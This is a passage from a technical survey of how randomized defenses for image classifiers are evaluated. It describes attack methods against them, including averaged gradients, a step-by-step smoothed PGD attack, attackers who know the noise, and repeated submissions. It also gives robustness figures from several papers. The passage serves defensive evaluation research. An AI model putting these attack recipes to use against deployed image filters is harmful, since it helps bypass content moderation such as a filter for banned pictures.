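The factor cancels, and the result reaches zero exactly at the decision boundary. Random search on this quantity would be noise-free and need only one query per reading. If the service returned probabilities, their logarithms would work equally well, except when a large $m$ makes the small probabilities round to zero. The only adaptive attack Dashtbani and colleagues ran on their defense was averaging, so the table does not cover this weakness.

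They also report that the success rate of unaveraged attacks on logit scaling rose only from 51.3% to 56.4% between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and they interpret this as real robustness. It is more likely that the attacks stalled. Square Attack usually stores the lowest loss so far and accepts only proposals that beat it, so if noise makes one loss misleadingly low, the attack can reject real improvements from then on.

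*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026), which shares an author with the logit scaling paper, avoids randomness because attackers can average it away. Its defense distorts the scores deterministically so that they point the attacker in a wrong direction. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.1% of images against this defense and 36.2% against logit scaling.

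### White-box and transferred attacks

Athalye and colleagues refused to count limits on an attacker's computing time as robustness. Query limits are different because a service can enforce them and watch for suspicious traffic. A defense that increases the number of queries an attack takes can therefore be useful, but only against attackers who need to query the model.

The theory behind the feature defense assumes that noise leaves the network's average output unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the average prediction is wrong, so under this assumption every image that fools the original network also fools the defended one. The noise only makes these images harder to find, and an attacker with the weights can still find them by computing gradients with the noise switched off, as in the corrected attack on activation pruning.

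Transfer attacks also avoid the queries. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses ordinary gradients to make adversarial images on it, and submits the finished images. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer attacks. Qin and colleagues explain that these attacks usually assume a substitute trained on the same data, which is hard to obtain in practice. The closest evidence is from Zhou and colleagues, who found that weight noise gave little protection against targeted attacks made on a noise-free copy of the network once the attacker enlarged the change to the image by about half. A substitute would guide the attacker less accurately than that copy because it differs from the target network, but noise would add little protection once the images lay well past the decision boundary.

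## Attacks stronger than plain averaging, and repeated attempts

Some noise defenses stayed more accurate than adversarial training even when attackers averaged gradients over the noise. Learn2Perturb, for example, still led by seven points or more. Such a margin can be real, because the attacker has to choose an image before the defender draws the noise, but it can also mean that the attack is still too weak. In 2022, researchers also averaged over small shifts of the image, which lowered the accuracy of Learn2Perturb and three similar defenses by a further 1 to 21 points. Even a real margin shrinks when the attacker can submit the same image again.

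### Two sets of noise draws

An attacker computes a change to the image using one set of noise draws, and the defender classifies the changed image using another. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) worked out when such an attack fails to change the prediction.

Let $D_c(x)$ be the correct class's lead over a wrong class $c$, averaged over the defender's draws. Let $\alpha_c$ be the angle between the attacker's change $\delta$ and the direction in which this lead falls fastest. If the class scores are linear in the pixel values, the prediction stays correct exactly when every wrong class satisfies

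$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{D_c(x)}{\|\nabla D_c(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance to the decision boundary along the attack's direction. If the lead is 2 and its gradient has length 4, the boundary is 0.5 away at its nearest point, and a change of length 0.6 in the best direction crosses it. In a direction 45 degrees from the best one, the boundary is 0.71 away, so a change of the same length fails. At 90 degrees or more, no change in that direction succeeds, however large.

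Real networks are not linear. If the gradient of the lead changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the denominator gains a term $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2$. The condition is then sufficient but no longer necessary for the prediction to stay the same.

Däubener and Fischer checked both versions on a Bayesian network for Fashion-MNIST, smoothed with Gaussian noise so that $L$ was at most 20. With $L = 20$, the extra term is 10 for a change of length 1, while the average gradient of a similar network had a length of only about 0.5. Almost no image met the condition with this term for larger attacks. The linear version predicted the measured accuracy well for small changes.

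They draw four conclusions from the angle:

- More attack draws make an attack stronger, because averaging removes noise from its direction and narrows the angle.
- No number of attack draws closes the angle completely, because the defender's gradient remains random.
- The number of draws the defender averages does not affect robustness. Averaging narrows the angle, which helps the attacker, but it also shortens the defender's noisy gradient, and on average the two effects cancel.
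- Networks are harder to attack if their gradients vary more between draws and if their mean gradient is shorter, since both widen the angle.

### What the remaining angle is worth

The angle that remains after heavy averaging sounds like lasting protection, but the cancellation in the third conclusion shows otherwise. Let $\mu$ be the mean, over the noise, of the direction in which the lead falls. In the linear case, a change of length $\eta$ lowers the defender's expected lead by

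$$\eta\;\mu\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\right].$$

With unlimited attack draws, $\delta$ points along $\mu$ and the fall is $\eta\|\mu\|_2$. The same step causes an equal fall in the averaged network, which has no noise. The angle between $\delta$ and each defender's gradient is still above zero because the gradient has a random part, but on average that part has no effect on the attack. Only an attacker who knew the defender's draws could exploit it.

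A small mean gradient is a real gain because it means the averaged network is flatter, while noise in the gradient only raises the number of draws the attack needs.

Däubener and Fischer's measurements allow a rough estimate of that number. In their Bayesian network, the mean gradient had a length of 0.52, and each of the 784 pixel gradients had a standard deviation of 0.03. A second network, an "infinite mixture" that learns its weight distribution by maximum likelihood, had a mean gradient of nearly the same length (0.50) but about three times the noise (0.10). The table shows how much of the exact attack's effect a single step achieves, assuming the noise is independent and evenly spread over the pixels.

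| Attack draws | Bayesian network | Infinite mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 18% |
| 10 | 88% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

An attack on the infinite mixture needs ten times as many draws as one on the Bayesian network to reach the same strength. A one-step attack with 100 draws and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 left the infinite mixture with 48.0% accuracy and the Bayesian network with 36.5%. Some of that difference is probably because the attack on the mixture was only at 88% strength.

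The experiments mostly support the claim about the defender's draws. Increasing the draws per prediction from 1 to 100 changed accuracy under attack by less than one point in five of six networks. In the sixth, the infinite mixture, accuracy under attack rose by 3.3 points and clean accuracy by 6.6. The cancellation concerns the average lead, but accuracy also depends on how much the lead varies between predictions, and it varies a lot in the infinite mixture.

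### Where extra draws stop helping

The number of draws at which an attack levels off depends on the perturbation budget as well as the noise. *DRIFT* used 5 draws per step in its tests, but it also includes an experiment with 5, 10 and 20. At a budget of 1/255, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, only 1.1 of which came from the last doubling. At 8/255 it lowered accuracy by about 19 points, 6.3 of which came from the last doubling, about half as much as from the first. If the effect kept halving with each doubling, further draws would lower accuracy by roughly another 6 points in total, so a test with 5 draws overstates robustness at this budget by 19 to 25 points.

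In contrast, *ADBM* (2024) re-evaluated an existing diffusion purification defense with full gradients and many draws, and found that neither more steps nor more draws made the attack more successful. A plateau like this suggests that further averaging won't help, though other kinds of attack may still do better.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% accuracy under a set of averaged-gradient attacks. Accuracy was lower on adversarial images transferred from another network under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, and the paper therefore does not call 76.63% a worst case. A transfer attack that beats white-box attacks is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, so this result weakens the paper's argument, based on Square Attack, that the defense's gradients were informative.

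### Smoothing a rugged loss

Averaging over noise draws gives the attacker an accurate gradient at one point. That gradient can still mislead if the loss surface is full of small ripples. Suppose the loss along one direction is

$$L(t) = t + 0.01\sin(500\,t).$$

The loss rises overall, with ripples only 0.01 high, but its slope is $1 + 5\cos(500t)$, which is negative at 44% of points. An attacker with the exact gradient would step the wrong way almost half the time, and more noise draws would not help. Averaging the slope at 16 random nearby points would give the right direction about 87% of the time.

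*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* builds an attack on this idea. It comes from the team that designed weight-covariance alignment and includes that defense among its targets. The attack replaces the loss with its average over small Gaussian shifts of the image,

$$\tilde L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

an operation that mathematicians call the Weierstrass transform. It then runs PGD as follows:

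1. Start from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Make 16 copies of the current image and add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ to each.
3. Compute the gradient at every copy for 16 draws of the network's own noise, and average all 256 gradients. For a deterministic network, one gradient per copy is enough.
4. Move every pixel value by 0.01 along the sign of the average, project back into the budget, and return to step 2.

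The team attacked four noise defenses: parametric noise injection, Learn2Perturb, weight-covariance alignment, and a network with independent learned noise in its last hidden layer. It also attacked two defenses without randomness. K-winners-take-all replaces the ReLU with a discontinuous function that keeps only the largest activations, and Anti-Adversaries puts an extra layer in front of the network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255.

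| Defense | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Independent noise, last layer | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
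| K-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing strengthened the attack in every row. The two deterministic defenses lost 17 to 25 points, so a rugged loss surface can mislead PGD even without noise. On wider networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the noise defenses lost 9 to 24 points. Smoothing also improved ZOO, a gradient-free attack that a rugged loss surface misleads in the same way.

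The number of steps mattered as much as the smoothing. Going from 10 to 100 steps of ordinary PGD cut Learn2Perturb's accuracy from 56.1% to 20.5%, far below the 43.9% for adversarial training alone in Jeddi and colleagues' 7-step test. For parametric noise injection, the fall to 31.4% contradicts Rakin and colleagues' finding that accuracy on a ResNet-18 stopped falling at about 40 steps.

The retrained networks may explain part of this. The team retrained all the noise defenses from the published instructions, and the results look weak for adversarially trained networks. Parametric noise injection kept 13.7%, while Rakin and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-20 kept 31.6% with its noise switched off, although under only seven steps of PGD. The team did not test an adversarially trained network without noise, which would have shown whether the defenses fell below their baseline. The results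 are good evidence that PGD overstated the robustness of the retrained networks, but weaker evidence about the original networks.

The 49.4% and 56.1% in the first column are identical to the figures Jeddi and colleagues published for a 7-step attack on the original networks, so the team may have copied them. A separate 10-step experiment measures how much each kind of averaging contributes.

| Defense | Neither | 16 noise draws | 16 image shifts | Both |
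|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 50.6% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 47.2% |
| Independent noise, last layer | 46.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 53.3% |

Averaging over noise draws or over shifts alone barely affected parametric noise injection, but doing both lowered its accuracy by 15.8 points. The team concludes that the two methods solve different problems. But the combined attack averages 256 gradients per step and the others average 16, so part of the gain could come from the larger number. Averaging 256 noise draws without shifts would test this. The team went up to 32 draws and reports that neither method alone matched the combination.

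Jeddi and colleagues' test with 80 noise draws left parametric noise injection at 48.65% accuracy, about the same as 16 draws did, which suggests that noise draws alone would not have lowered it to 34.8%. For weight-covariance alignment, ordinary averaging seems to explain most of the drop, since it lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and smoothing lowered it by only 5.1 more.

The paper also proves that the smoothed loss becomes more accurate as the number of shifts grows. But for a CIFAR-10 image with 16 shifts, the proven bound on the error at 95% confidence is about 2.5 times the largest variation in the loss that the proof allows, so it guarantees nothing at the settings used. The evidence for using 16 is experimental, since raising both numbers from 16 to 32 hardly lowered accuracy further.

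### An attacker who knows the noise

A margin can also survive because no single change fools the network on every draw. Suppose a network has two equally likely noise patterns. A change $+\delta$ fools it under the first pattern only, and $-\delta$ under the second only. An attacker who knows the pattern always wins. An attacker who has to choose first wins half the time against a single-draw prediction, and no amount of gradient averaging improves on that. In general,

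$$\min_{\delta}\ \Pr_\omega\big[\text{correct on } x+\delta\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\omega\Big[\min_{\delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big(\text{correct on } x+\delta\big)\Big].$$

The left side is accuracy against an attacker who does not know the draw, and the right side is accuracy against one who does.

This gap can be large for diffusion purification. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu et al. (2024) attacked DiffPure, the best-known defense of this type, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 69.0% with one noise draw per step and 56.0% with ten. When they then gave the attacker the actual noise values, their purification models lost most of their robustness. A version that adds noise only when it first corrupts the image, then cleans it up deterministically, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that initial noise.

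*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) collects the robustness estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The original estimate was 70.64%. Two re-evaluations with full gradients and averaging gave 46.84% and 45.83%, and an attack with access to the noise reduced it to 16.8%. Liu and Wei divide the robustness of such a defense into the part that remains when the noise is fixed and the part due to randomness, which they call gradient masking that averaging cannot remove.

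Their measurements show why it is so large. The directions of change had a correlation of only 0.22 when they purified the same image with different noise, but 0.93 when they kept the noise fixed and varied the image slightly. The noise therefore affects the output much more than the attacker's change does, so a change fitted to one draw of noise tends to fail on the next.

If the white-box attacker does not know the random values drawn at test time, it is too harsh to dismiss the remainder as masking. A limit that no such attacker can get past is robustness, as in the two-pattern example. But it holds only if the defender draws fresh noise and keeps it secret, and the attacker gets a single attempt.

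### Trying again

An attacker who can resubmit an image needs the network to misclassify it only once. If the network labels the image correctly with probability $p$ on each pass, it gets all of $N$ independent passes right with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.9$, the attacker has a 10% chance of success on one attempt and an 88% chance of at least one success in 20.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. By contrast, a deterministic version of the same network, which reuses one fixed noise draw for every prediction, has a 10% chance of being wrong on the image, however many times the attacker tries.

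Averaging over many passes helps the defender, but not for every image. If there are two classes and the network gets an image right on 60% of passes, a majority vote over 101 passes is wrong about 2% of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 34%. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes. When the attacker resubmitted unaltered images, the random version was less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size they tried, including 100.

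How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on the system. One success may be enough to get a banned picture past a filter, but a service that limits repeated submissions removes most of the advantage. The analysis covers only resubmissions of the same input.

Repeated attempts also distort measurements of robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* points out that the model will eventually misclassify even an unaltered image if it is tested often enough. A series of attacks on one image therefore lowers measured accuracy by chance, so the paper keeps the same noise vectors throughout each series. *Stochastic Security* found many images whose label changed between predictions averaged over about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. It argues that an attack should count as successful only if the more precise average is wrong.

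Testers can also make the opposite error of stopping an attack too early. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack on diffusion purification, keeps optimizing after the first misclassification, because one misclassification does not show that the image reliably fools the model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* advises testers to average the gradients within one attack instead of running many failed attacks and pooling their results.

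*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) argues that a fixed set of adversarial examples makes no sense for a random classifier, and defines success as a rate instead. If the rate of correct predictions were measured for each image, the average over images would give accuracy against a single attempt. Raising each image's rate to the power $N$ before averaging would give accuracy against an attacker who makes $N$ attempts.

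### Removing the randomness

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps at all against white-box attacks. They made three defenses deterministic by resetting the random seed before every prediction, then ran PGD against the random and deterministic versions of each on CIFAR-10.

- **Randomized smoothing** was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used five or more noisy copies per prediction.
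- **An energy-based defense**, which adds noise to an image and then moves it toward images that a generative model considers likely, gave nearly identical results with fixed and fresh noise.
- **DiffPure** kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise draw and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between two draws gave 83%, and alternating between three matched fresh noise.

They conclude that all three owe their robustness to deterministic processing and that defenses should avoid randomness where possible. They concede that fixing the noise makes a defense easier to attack for someone who can only query the model, and that randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee if an attacker knows the noise.

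A deterministic network also allows a more direct test. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of possible images, lay a grid over the permitted changes along them, and classify every grid point. They compare the result with random sampling and with PGD confined to the same directions, which shows whether PGD misses adversarial examples that the grid finds.

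They tried the method on k-winners-take-all with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The table gives the share of images for which each method found an adversarial example, counting only images known to have one.

| Network | Grid | Random sampling | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| K-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 91% |

Repeated PGD found every vulnerable image on the undefended network, but a single run missed more than a third of the vulnerable images on the defended one. The gap was larger in six directions, where 20 runs of PGD found 83% of the vulnerable images and the grid found 100%.

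The grid search would not work on a random network. Nine points along each of six directions make 531,441 images, so a network that errs by chance on one pass in 100,000 would almost certainly err on at least one of them. The search also covers only six directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image, so finding no errors does not show that the network is safe. It is mainly useful for detecting attacks that fail.

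### Freezing the noise and restoring it

Carlini and colleagues recommend running an existing attack on the network with one frozen noise draw, then gradually restoring the randomness. Lucas and colleagues' experiment on DiffPure happens to follow these steps. Accuracy under attack was 67% with one frozen draw, 83% with two draws and 88% with fresh ones. DiffPure classifies about 89% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack had almost no effect once the noise was fully restored. Because DiffPure's classifier has had no adversarial training, the 67% shows, by the standard of this check, that the attack needed repair. Lucas and colleagues instead took it as evidence that most of the protection comes from deterministic denoising.

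The later results support that reading. Accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the noise, so most of the 67% was probably due to the earlier attack's failure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already questioned the original DiffPure tests, partly because their gradients depended on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

With the repaired attack, accuracy is 16.8% when the attacker knows the noise and about 46% when the noise is random and the attacker averages over it. Most of this 29-point difference is probably the benefit of noise that the attacker cannot predict, rather than a result of poor averaging, because *ADBM* found that more draws and steps did not help the attack. The gap between 46% and the originally claimed 70.64% came from the faulty attack. This division is approximate because the figures come from different implementations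 and samples of test images.

The check is simple for noise added to weights or activations, because freezing one draw of the noise gives an ordinary network. An adversarially trained network keeps some robustness with its noise frozen, so the attack should do about as well on it as on an adversarially trained network without noise.
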